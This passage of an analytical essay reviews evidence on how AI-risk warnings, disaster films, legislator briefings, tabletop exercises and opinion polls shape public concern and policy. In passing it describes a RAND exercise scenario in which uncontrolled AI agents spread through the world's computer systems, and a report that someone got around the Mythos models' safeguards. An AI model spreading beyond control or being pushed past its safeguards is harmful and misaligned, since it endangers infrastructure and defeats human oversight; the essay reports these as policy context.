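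The result for policy support is more worrying for AI campaigners, because the messages reduced support among people whose initial belief in climate change was about 65 out of 100 or lower. Few participants scored that low, and the average was 85.7. But most people are much less convinced that AI could cause extinction than these participants were about climate change, so a typical reader of an AI scenario may have more in common with the climate doubters than with the average participant. However, many climate doubters have heard the case for years and rejected it, sometimes for political reasons, so someone who has never thought about AI takeover may be easier to persuade.

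Fear can attract people to a movement when the message also gives them something definite to do. *Tell, don’t ask* (Shreedhar, 2026) reports on a Facebook trial with Extinction Rebellion in three cities. The most successful advertisements combined pictures of flooding with a blunt instruction, "don't stand by idly", and invited people to register interest in a local talk. Polite requests did worse in all three cities, whatever the picture. Pictures of protests, which Extinction Rebellion normally uses, were less effective than pictures of flooding. The researchers could count only clicks, so they don't know how many people came to the talks.

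The trial also suggests that people's responses depend heavily on what they already associate with the danger. Cardiff had a higher objective risk of flooding than the other cities, but people there responded less than people in Birmingham. Shreedhar points out that people won't respond to a risk unless they know about it and connect it with climate change. Most people at least know what a flood looks like, but an advertisement about loss of control over AI has no comparable photograph to use, and a picture of a robot would probably remind people of films.

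### What two disaster films changed

A film can show people a danger they have trouble picturing. *The Day After*, a television drama about a nuclear attack on the American Midwest, drew about 100 million viewers on 20 November 1983. Trippenbach and colleagues cite it as a film that affected both public opinion and policy.

The surveys don't support the first part of that claim very well. In *Before and After The Day After* (1986), William Adams and colleagues reported telephone surveys from just before and just after the broadcast, which found almost no change in Americans' opinions about nuclear weapons policy. The psychologists Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak had concluded in 1985 that the film affected attitudes much less than people had predicted. Most viewers presumably already believed that nuclear war would be horrific, and the movement to freeze nuclear arsenals had been prominent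 for more than a year.

Most of the evidence about the film's effect on policy comes from Ronald Reagan's diary. He watched a tape of the film at Camp David on 10 October, almost six weeks before the public saw it, and called it very effective and said it "left me greatly depressed". In the same entry he wrote that the United States had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war, a conclusion that supporters of disarmament and of a military build-up could both have agreed with.

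Reagan made a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union in January 1984 and signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of nuclear missiles in 1987. However, he had expressed a horror of nuclear weapons well before he saw the film, and he received a sobering briefing on American plans for nuclear war the same autumn he saw it. According to a popular story, he later sent the director, Nicholas Meyer, a telegram crediting the film with a part in the treaty, but Meyer has called the story a myth. Reagan's diary is good evidence that the film upset him, but it gives little reason to think that the film changed what he did.

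The film's possible influence on Reagan gives some support to the idea that a work made for the public can also reach decision-makers. Any such influence came from a private screening, which looks more like targeted engagement than wide publication. But ABC paid for the film because it expected a huge television audience, and a president might not have set aside an evening for a drama that nobody else was going to watch.

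Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that an AI story could repeat the success of *The Day After*. They argue that nuclear destruction was within human experience in 1983, because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. This is a reasonable explanation of how vivid the film could seem, but familiarity also meant that viewers had little to learn from it. An AI scenario may be the first serious account of the danger that a reader has met, so it could change beliefs more than the film did while frightening people less.

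*The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), in which climate change brings on a new ice age within days, is closer to AI scenarios in that scientists thought its timescale absurd. Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed American adults after its release for *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004). Of those who had seen the film, 83% were somewhat or very worried about global warming, compared with 72% of those who hadn't. About half of the viewers said the film had made them more worried. People who worry about the climate may have been more likely to see it, so the gap of 11 percentage points probably overstates the film's effect.

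Only about a tenth of American adults had seen the film by then, and Leiserowitz found no shift in national opinion. If 10% of the population had become 11 percentage points more likely to worry, the national figure would have risen by about one point, which an ordinary poll can't detect. But the film got more than ten times as much news coverage as the IPCC's main report of 2001, so it influenced attention much more than opinion.

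In *Does Tomorrow Ever Come?* (2006), Thomas Lowe and colleagues questioned British cinema-goers before and after they watched *The Day After Tomorrow*, and held focus groups later. Viewers came out more concerned about climate change and other environmental risks, and many wanted to act but didn't know how. They also had trouble separating the science from the fiction, and thought extreme events were less likely to result from climate change than they had before seeing the film. Andrew Balmford and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2004, likewise found that the film made British audiences' understanding of climate change less accurate.

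Seeing a danger in an implausible film may make the danger itself seem implausible. AI scenarios are vulnerable to this because people already associate AI takeover with Hollywood. Unlike a filmmaker, a scenario's author can add footnotes, explain each step and say which parts are uncertain. But this helps only people who read the explanations, and someone who hears a summary of *AI 2027* from a friend will hear about the killer AI without them.

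### Carl Sagan and nuclear winter

After ABC broadcast *The Day After*, it held a live discussion in which the astronomer Carl Sagan warned that a real nuclear war would be even worse than the film. He and four other scientists had calculated that smoke from burning cities could block out sunlight and cool the land to far below freezing, an effect they called nuclear winter. Sagan described it to the public on 30 October 1983 in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers across the United States. The scientific paper didn't appear in *Science* until 23 December.

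Critics accused Sagan of campaigning before other scientists could check the work. That was only partly fair, because about a hundred scientists had examined the results at a closed meeting in April. But the team's very simple model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out winds and the heat stored in the oceans. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a more realistic model and found much milder cooling, which some people called a "nuclear autumn". This made Sagan's public warning that even a fairly small nuclear war might cause the catastrophe look overconfident.

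Sagan's credibility suffered more in 1991. Before the Gulf War, he warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might disrupt farming across much of South Asia. Iraqi forces set fire to more than 600 wells, but little of the smoke rose high enough to spread that far, and Sagan later admitted his mistake. Sceptics also cited the mistake as a reason to doubt nuclear winter, although burning oil wells and burning cities are different cases. More recent climate models have again found that smoke from a nuclear war could cause severe cooling.

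In 1992 the members of the National Academy of Sciences voted not to admit Sagan. Some colleagues blamed resentment of his popular work, but he had been a television star since 1980, so it is impossible to say how much the publicity about nuclear winter contributed. The academy gave him a medal for public service in 1994. On the benefit side, Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that learning about nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. Politicians' recollections of their own motives are weak evidence, but Soviet scientists had run their own models, so Gorbachev didn't have to rely on Sagan.

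People who publish AI scenarios are more vulnerable to being discredited than Sagan was. Other scientists could replace his model with a better one, and the dispute narrowed as they did. A scenario about AI takeover depends much more on its authors' judgement, so harm to their reputation weakens the argument more. Their forecasts will also be tested sooner. Sagan's prediction about the oil fires suggests that one failed prediction on a related subject can discredit an untested warning, which is a good reason to avoid making confident side predictions for publicity.

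### Stories about the reader's own life

*The Day After* was about people in Kansas, and *AI 2027* is mostly about researchers and officials. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the reader is the main character. Its system asks people about their circumstances, invents the start of a policy-related crisis in their own lives, and offers short suggestions as they write the rest. The suggestions mostly add concrete detail, leaving participants to supply the feelings.

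In the first experiment, with 1,007 people, some participants wrote about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because the government had cut grants for training scientists and doctors. In the second, with 894 people, some wrote about a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their daily lives. Other participants read an expert-written story about the same policy area or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

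| Effect of the As-If Machine, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite security |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closeness of the risk, compared with the vignette | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with the vignette | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

Co-writing made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but it substantially changed policy attitudes only for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this because satellite security is less politically divisive. Familiarity may be another reason. In the first experiment, people who already knew something about science funding hardly changed their attitudes, while those who knew little changed theirs by 0.32 compared with the vignette.

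Differences between the experiments make them harder to compare. The second used seven policy questions instead of two, with scales that left more room for attitudes to rise. The vignette about satellites described an attack, much like the stories participants wrote, but the one about science funding was a hopeful account of a girl whose cancer went into remission after a new treatment. The science funding comparison therefore tested a worrying story against a hopeful one, as well as a personal story against someone else's.

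Of the evidence from outside AI, the satellite experiment may apply best to AI, because most people know little about the subject, can't protect satellites themselves, and haven't lived through anything like the attack in the story. Participants still became more supportive of spending on security and more willing to oppose cuts. This suggests that stories about unfamiliar risks can affect policy attitudes even without a past disaster. The As-If Machine's stories were also about disruption that the writer survives. They would be easy to adapt to a scenario in which AI takes someone's job or a hospital loses control of its systems, but a first-person story about extinction has to end when the danger arrives.

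The climate experiment is a reason not to expect too much from making a danger feel close. Making climate change feel nearer raised belief more than any of the other ten interventions did, yet it was one of those that reduced tree planting. The As-If Machine doesn't include a comparable test, because its experiments measured what people said they would support or do and gave them nothing to sign. Its effect on how close an event feels also doesn't depend on how likely the event is. Campaigners could use it to help people grasp a serious danger, but a company or government could just as easily use it to make an unlikely one feel urgent.

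## What is known about briefing decision-makers directly

Ministers and legislators can do much more about AI than ordinary readers of *AI 2027* can, so the helplessness that weakens many public warnings should matter less in a briefing. But it is harder to find out whether briefings work. Most are private, and few leave a public record. The people who describe them afterwards are usually the advocates who asked for them, and advocates have little reason to publicize briefings that persuaded no one.

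### An email to 7,300 offices

One experiment avoids this problem because the researchers assigned the messages at random and counted the offices that ignored them. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. Of their six emails, two told a story about AI, two offered expert information, and two gave only the think tank's background, as a control. In each pair, one email emphasised technological competition and the other emphasised ethics. Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, give two examples of the stories, one about the growing rivalry between the United States and China and one about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition.

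Every email included an invitation to a webinar for state legislators. The researchers measured engagement by whether recipients clicked a link to the story or fact sheet, registered for the webinar or attended it. Stories raised engagement by 34% compared with the control, and expert information by 28%. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. Legislators also responded equally to ethics and economics, whatever their party.

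These are relative increases, so they can describe small numbers of offices. If, for example, each type of message went to about 2,430 offices and 5% of the control group engaged, then about 122 offices engaged in the control group, 156 in the expert information group and 163 in the story group.

This kind of engagement shows that an office paid some attention to the material, but not that the material influenced policy. An aide may have clicked on the link, and a legislator who attends a webinar has agreed only to listen. The experiment didn't measure whether anyone cited the material, sponsored a bill or voted differently because of it. The researchers also invited the legislators to complete a survey, and 129 offices, or about 2%, took part, according to Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff in *How New Issues Become Polarized*.

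The experiment suggests that people who write to legislators needn't replace stories with technical facts. But the stories were about an arrest and a rivalry that already existed, and an office might react very differently to a story about human extinction in 2030. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI engaged more, so the effect may be smaller now that AI is a familiar subject.

In Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Adam Zelizer described a study design that gets closer to policy. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills in a southern state legislature, met about 75 legislators and briefed each of them on four bills chosen at random. He could then compare the positions of briefed and unbriefed legislators on the same bill, using roughly 300 pairings of legislator and bill with a briefing and 900 without. The programme introduced his work as an optimistic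 account of lawmakers. AI campaigners could run a similar test cheaply by choosing at random which legislators to approach first, then comparing what the two groups had said and signed before the second group's meetings began.

### What officials tell researchers

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected county, municipal and township officials, one of 524 officials in spring 2022 and one of 504 in May and June 2023. ChatGPT came out between them. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, and the share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

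That is a big change for one year, and private briefings probably didn't cause it. Hatz and colleagues note that many analysts attribute the surge in AI regulation to ChatGPT, but they can't rule out other influences. The second survey took place after the pause letter and around the time of the extinction statement, so public warnings may have contributed.

In the same surveys, 52% of officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, which suggests a need for briefings. However, 57% thought they were unlikely to make such decisions in the next few years, so many would have had little use for a briefing at the time.

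The two studies seem to disagree about polarisation. Among local officials, the gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether to regulate AI fell from 32 percentage points to 16. Jacobson and colleagues, who combined their survey of state legislators with case studies of state laws, concluded that opportunities for bipartisan action have narrowed since 2022. Both findings can be right, because the parties can easily agree that government should do something about AI, and the disputes that Jacobson and colleagues describe began when legislators moved on to stronger policy tools. An advocate who wins general support for regulation in a meeting may therefore find it harder to win support for those tools.

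### ControlAI in Westminster

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, has published unusually detailed figures about its briefings. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026) reports that about three staff began contacting British parliamentarians in December 2024 and had held more than 160 meetings by May 2026. By then 125 parliamentarians had signed the group's statement. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) gives a worldwide total of 279 lawmakers by March 2026.

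Anyone can check the signatures, which are public, but the meetings aren't public because MPs don't have to disclose whom they meet. The assessment was written by members of a community that some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI commented on the draft. They acknowledge the conflict of interest and conclude that ControlAI deserves more funding.

The statement is milder than ControlAI's own position. Its signatories note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, which a signatory can accept without thinking extinction likely. They praise specialised AI, warn that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and ask the government to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". lgonza classes this last point as a demanding request, which seems too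 generous because the government had already made the promise. According to *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026), ControlAI now argues for a ban in its briefings. The statement doesn't mention one, so we can't assume that all 125 signatories support a ban.

About 48.5% of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so more than a third of the 125 apparently came some other way, such as by email. Politicians who accept a meeting about superintelligence are likely to be more sympathetic than those who don't reply, so the same rate wouldn't apply to the rest of Parliament.

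ControlAI also asks the public to write to politicians, which allows a rough comparison with briefings. Its British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, and lgonza estimates that these led directly to between 5 and 10 signatures, or about one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Briefings led to about one signature for every two meetings. But an email costs ControlAI almost nothing, and it may also help it get meetings with politicians.

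No law has followed so far. The Lords held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a ControlAI supporter, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill with the group's help. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened severe harm to life, critical infrastructure or national security. It would also require a report on the causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. The Commons had not considered it by early May.

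Most of the people ControlAI persuaded lacked the power to act alone. British transparency records for October 2024 to December 2025 list at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. The group says it has briefed the prime minister's office, and on its *Campaign Statement* page it says it presented a full draft bill there. Outsiders cannot tell whether ministers read the draft, or how carefully.

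lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and finds that it recruited parliamentarians unusually fast. The comparison also shows what speed can't buy. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs from 2005 and ended with the Climate Change Act of 2008. The People's Pledge, which helped bring about the referendum on leaving the European Union, started when 61% of the public already wanted one. Both contributed to major changes in law or the constitution, and both had large numbers of voters behind them. The authors chose campaigns that were well known and fairly successful, however, so their list can't show how many popular campaigns achieved nothing.

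In the United States, the equivalent of about one full-time employee briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices over nine months. The warnings from Coxon and others at Anthropic in September 2026 alarmed Congress (Solender, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, 2026). Within days, dozens of lawmakers from both parties were promoting proposals (Hindustan Times, *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, 2026). The public warnings evidently prompted that rush. Earlier briefings may have helped some offices respond faster, but showing this would require comparing briefed offices with similar unbriefed ones.

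### Playing through a crisis

In a tabletop exercise, officials make decisions inside a scenario instead of hearing about it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation. Each run lasted two hours and had 10 to 16 players, playing senior members of the National Security Council. In the first turn, the players faced a massive cyberattack from an unknown source. In the second, set about a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through the world's computer systems.

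The players' preferred response depended almost entirely on whom they blamed. Their responses to China were incompatible with their responses to terrorists or a rogue AI, so they wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly. They also wanted more resilient infrastructure and a plan written before the crisis. Many thought that an effective response to the rogue AI might be nearly impossible by the second turn. The players' requests are more specific than the views people express by signing a statement, and an official could start work on them the next day.

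The RAND exercise doesn't show that anyone became more worried about rogue AI. The organisers told the players that AI agents had caused the attack, so accepting this was part of the game. Note-takers recorded what people said, but the report does not compare the players' beliefs before and after the game. RAND's funders include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both major donors to work on AI risk, though RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings.

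Other exercises have the same gap. Another report in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series covers ten sessions about an AI-generated virus, with 119 participants. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) put 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France in charge of a crisis in which criminals used a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. The officials concluded they needed their own experts to evaluate AI models, because they had been relying on the developer's account of the risk. They also thought specific, practical information for the people most exposed was more useful than broad warnings or silence. That judgement concerned a crisis already under way, but it matches the finding from health research that people respond better when they are told what would work.

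*Intelligence Rising*, a game about a race to build advanced AI, has a longer record. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports what the facilitators learned from 43 games, but leaves evaluations by the players to later work. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) reported that representatives and staff from two House committees took part in a war game in July 2026 about AI-enabled Chinese cyberattacks during a crisis over Taiwan.

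Organisers could measure the effect of these exercises quite easily. They already have a dozen or more officials in a room for two hours, so they could ask each official how likely a loss of control over AI is, ask again three months later, and check whether anyone had commissioned a plan. They could also give half of the players an AI crisis and the other half an ordinary cyberattack, to see whether the AI made any difference.

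### Do gains made by insiders last?

Transformer credits the insider strategy with three main achievements in government: President Biden's executive order on AI, the British AI Security Institute and parts of the EU's AI Act. It also calls these gains fragile, and they have fared differently.

| Measure | Legal form | What happened later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Executive order | President Trump rescinded it in January 2025 |
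| UK AI Security Institute, 2023 | Government body without a founding statute | It survived a change of government and a change of name |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Legislation | The EU postponed some of its duties |

The delay to the AI Act weakens the campaigners' case less than it may seem to. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reported that the EU had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. These include systems used for hiring and credit decisions. The Act's separate obligations for the most capable general-purpose models, which bear more directly on existential risk, began to apply in August 2025.

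Legal form is at least as good an explanation as public salience for why some policies in the table lasted and others didn't. A president can cancel an executive order with a signature, whereas the EU had to pass another law just to delay parts of the AI Act. The British institute may have survived because ministers find it useful and it poses little threat to anyone, since it can't force companies to hand over models.

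*Setting the Agenda for AI*, Daniel Schiff's dissertation, found that experts rather than the public were driving American AI policy, but all three measures took their final form after ChatGPT had made AI front-page news. Officials also seldom say whose advice they followed, so it is uncertain how much credit insiders deserve.

Public support could still help protect a measure once it exists. The Climate Change Act is still law after several changes of government. If public opinion is more effective at blocking changes than at starting them, as Bashir's data suggested, voters who know about a safety rule and like it are well placed to prevent its repeal. Few voters could have defended the reporting requirements in Biden's order, because few had heard of them. Parliamentary support is also less secure than a count of signatures suggests. The Conservative Environment Network had more than 130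 MPs at its peak and only 49 after the 2024 election.

### The Mythos briefing

Vice President JD Vance's alarm about AI in spring 2026 reportedly came partly from a White House briefing on a real system, Anthropic's Mythos model, although he had already talked publicly about *AI 2027* a year earlier. Mythos was so good at finding weaknesses in software that Anthropic withheld it from the public. According to the *Wall Street Journal*'s *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (2026), Vance told the heads of the largest AI companies on a call in April that such models could enable attacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. In February 2025, he had warned a summit in Paris that overregulation could kill the industry.

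The account relies on unnamed people familiar with the call and doesn't identify who gave the briefing. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) offers some support for its timing, relaying a CNBC report that Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had questioned company heads a week before the release. The two lists of participants differ slightly, so there may have been more than one call. If the CNBC report is right, Vance was worried before the public could react to Mythos.

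Policy followed within weeks, though in a weakened form. The White House asked Anthropic not to expand access to Mythos and considered an order creating formal oversight of the most advanced models. Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026), relaying a later *Wall Street Journal* report, says that the White House adviser David Sacks persuaded Trump in May to drop the planned order, and that Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then pushed for a scaled-back version. The order Trump signed in June set up voluntary vetting for up to a month before release, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

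Ten days later the administration took a much harder line. It ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for every customer to comply. The government believed someone had found a way around the models' safeguards. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a report that the order followed a private warning to the White House from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. If the report is accurate, one well-placed executive with a specific complaint got a faster and harsher response than any campaign group has.

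Officials could test the claim about Mythos for themselves. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing in June that the head of the National Security Agency had said Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. An official later confirmed to the Associated Press that it had found vulnerabilities there. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists replied that Mythos was "not uniquely good" at such work, but if they are right, the concern extends to other AI models. Officials cannot test a warning about future loss of control in the same way, because a convincing demonstration would be the disaster itself or something close to it.

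Evidence about hacking may make people readier to consider worse dangers. At a House subcommittee roundtable on 16 April, many members brought up Mythos, and the Republican Eli Crane asked whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) also records members' worries about pornography, energy use and government data, so extinction was one of many subjects. One panellist said he didn't think AI would kill everyone but still urged the government to fund safety research.

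Smith and colleagues had designed their exercises on the assumption that American policy on advanced AI would develop mainly in response to crises. Mythos fits that assumption. If it holds, the most useful result of a briefing may be a plan that officials can use when something frightens them. The *Wall Street Journal* called the administration's response to Mythos chaotic, which suggests that officials may not have had such a plan.

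## What opinion polls show after three years of warnings

How worried Americans appear to be about AI depends heavily on how pollsters word the question. In September 2026, 73% of Americans told one pollster they were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. In October, about 1% told another that technology was the country's most important problem. The best evidence of change therefore comes from questions that a pollster has repeated word for word.

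### Worry about extinction fell before it rose

The polling company YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". It put the question to 20,810 adults in April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and to a smaller sample in November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a survey from late 2024 with the same wording, and YouGov (2025) gives two later figures.

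| When | Very or somewhat concerned |
| --- | --- |
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

The April 2023 poll came less than two weeks after the pause letter, so the series has no reading from before that year's warnings. The extinction statement followed in May, yet Americans' worry was slightly lower in November and had dropped ten points by the end of 2024. Any rise in worry that the statement caused had faded within six months.

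British polling shows a jump in concern about AI around the time of the extinction statement. In 2016, when YouGov asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, only 5% chose robots or AI. YouGov (2023) reported a sudden ten-point increase, which it linked to both the statement and the spread of ChatGPT.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of American liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about this by about the start of September 2026. If moderates fell in between, the national figure was around half, probably the highest in the series.

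The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, asks more broadly whether people are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in mid-2026. Nearly all of that rise happened between December 2022 and August 2023, when the share went from 38% to 52%. Those eight months included ChatGPT's rapid spread, the release of GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement. After three more years of warnings, the share was about the same. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a long blog essay, inaccurately describes the rise as steady.

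### How wording produces high figures

In October 2025, Yahoo News and YouGov asked 1,770 Americans how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely. In the AI Impacts survey, the median American put the chance of extinction or something close to it at 11%. Someone who believes that could reasonably call the outcome "somewhat likely", so the 53% figure does not show that a majority expects it to happen.

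People use such phrases freely, as an earlier YouGov question shows. YouGov asked about nine possible causes of extinction, and 44% of Americans called AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. But 70% said the same of nuclear weapons, 62% of an act of God and 25% of an alien invasion. These answers make little sense if "somewhat likely" means a probability above one half, because humanity can be wiped out only once. Respondents rated each threat separately and did not have to choose which one they expected.

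Naming AI in a poll question may not make much difference to how many people say they are concerned. When YouGov asked about the chance that an unspecified "technology" would end the human race, 41% were concerned, close to the 43% who were concerned about AI in June 2025. But some of the 41% were presumably thinking of AI anyway, and others of nuclear weapons.

The phrase "concerned about the possibility" is also ambiguous. Two people who both think extinction is very unlikely may answer differently, one saying "very concerned" because it would be terrible and the other "not very concerned" because it probably won't happen.

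Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used even looser wording, asking about concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Respondents could count among the 73% who were concerned without believing that the threat would materialise. The next table compares this result with the others.

| What people said | Poll | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
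| Concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov, June 2025 | 43% |
| Likely that AI will destroy humanity | Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | 53% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity | POLITICO/Public First, mid-September 2026 | 63% |
| Concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | Quinnipiac, late September 2026 | 73% |
| Technology is the country's most important problem | Gallup, October 2026 | 1% |

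It would be a mistake to read the first four results, which happen to be in date order, as fear of extinction rising by ten points at a time. SmarterArticles makes a smaller version of this mistake when it compares the 53% with the 63% and concludes that belief "rose on cue" after the warnings of September 2026. The 63% includes the 26% of respondents who saw a moderate risk. Only 37% thought the risk was significant or that destruction was almost certain. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), apparently about the same poll, has an accurate headline, but there is a majority only if the people who chose "moderate" are counted.

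### One per cent

Each month Gallup asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, without offering a list of answers. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table has no separate line for AI. The nearest category, the advancement of computers and technology, was at 1% in August, September and October 2026. Gallup interviews about a thousand people each time, so 1% is roughly ten people, some of whom may not have mentioned AI.

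The AI Futures Project's prediction that 4% would name AI in Gallup's poll in 2027 can't be checked yet, but it looks less pessimistic than it did. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained thought it underestimated public discontent about AI systems that could hack on their own. In defense of the figure, the AI Futures Project argued that the most frightening capabilities would stay secret and that this poll's results are very hard to shift. The capabilities didn't stay secret in 2026, when Anthropic announced what Mythos could do and the news reached Congress. The second argument has held up better, as the Gallup figure remained at 1%.

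AI competes for public concern with problems people face every day. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) reports answers to a similar question from 107 countries and territories, where the economy, work, governance and safety came top. According to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026), a median of 23% named the economy, more than double the share for any of the other three.

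Giving people a list of issues produces a somewhat higher number, such as the 6% in Jain's poll, although voters there could also pick two issues. A list can also hide concern about an issue it omits. SmarterArticles cites a Gallup survey of 16 domestic worries, in which healthcare came first and AI was absent, as a sign that Americans don't worry about AI. But if AI wasn't on the list, the survey couldn't have measured worry about it.

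Gallup's 1% may understate how much AI matters politically. The Seismic Foundation argues that the public sees AI as part of a larger complaint that life is becoming less secure. In its survey, women and people on lower incomes were more worried about AI than average, while optimism was concentrated among men and the better-off. Someone who fears losing a job to AI but answers "unemployment" isn't counted in the technology category. A politician could still win that person's vote with a policy on AI and jobs, though probably not with one on superintelligence.

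### Support for regulation was high from the start

In 2023 YouGov tested three versions of a question about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 58% with no introduction, 61% after an argument in favour and 60% after arguments on both sides. The introduction hardly affected support for a pause, though it did affect answers about extinction.

The choice of answers matters more. In the POLITICO poll, 48% agreed that AI was "good enough" and that development should pause, while 31% wanted to carry on. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted companies to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development, not stop it. These results suggest that PauseAI's demand is less popular than a milder version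 of it. They don't show that support for a pause has fallen since 2023, because many people who would choose a pause over carrying on presumably prefer a slowdown when a poll offers one.

Support for regulating AI extends beyond the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. On average, people in all seven countries agreed that AI requires regulation. Because it is easy to agree with such a general statement, the researchers also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people repeatedly chose between two invented proposals whose features varied at random. For example, one proposal might favour safety and government control, and the other innovation and self-regulation by companies.

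Proposals that put safety first were 12 percentage points more likely to win than those that put innovation first. This was about four times the effect of proposing government rather than company control, or international rather than national rules. The preference for safety appeared in every country, although in China it narrowly missed statistical significance. The proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people would trade innovation against existential risk, but it shows that people can want caution without thinking about extinction.

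In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down. With salience at 1%, legislators can ignore that majority at little electoral risk. This is why campaigners still work so hard to get the attention of a public that already agrees with them.

### Two accounts of the Seismic survey

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. They ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem, and only 31% were confident that it would benefit humanity.

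Accounts conflict on whether concern about loss of control has fallen. According to a forum post, the survey showed a drop from 67% to 36%. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic, write that concern about such scenarios has held steady at around 60%, citing the Seismic report and another source.

A survey carried out in a single month can't show a fall over time unless it repeats a question from an earlier one. The 67% and the 36% may therefore come from different surveys, or from different questions or groups in the same survey. Perhaps the higher figures measure concern and the lower one measures how many people think loss of control is likely. Trippenbach and colleagues' article is consistent with this, since it cites the same report for the claim that the public thinks catastrophe unlikely. But this is a guess, because the article's 60% refers to "various polls" and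 is given without the question wording.

A real drop of 31 points would be unusually large. The largest fall in YouGov's series was 10 points over about 20 months, and Pew's figure barely changed after 2023. Until pollsters use matching wording, the 67% and 36% are poor evidence that the public has stopped worrying, and the 60% is poor evidence that its views have stayed the same.

### Before and after September 2026

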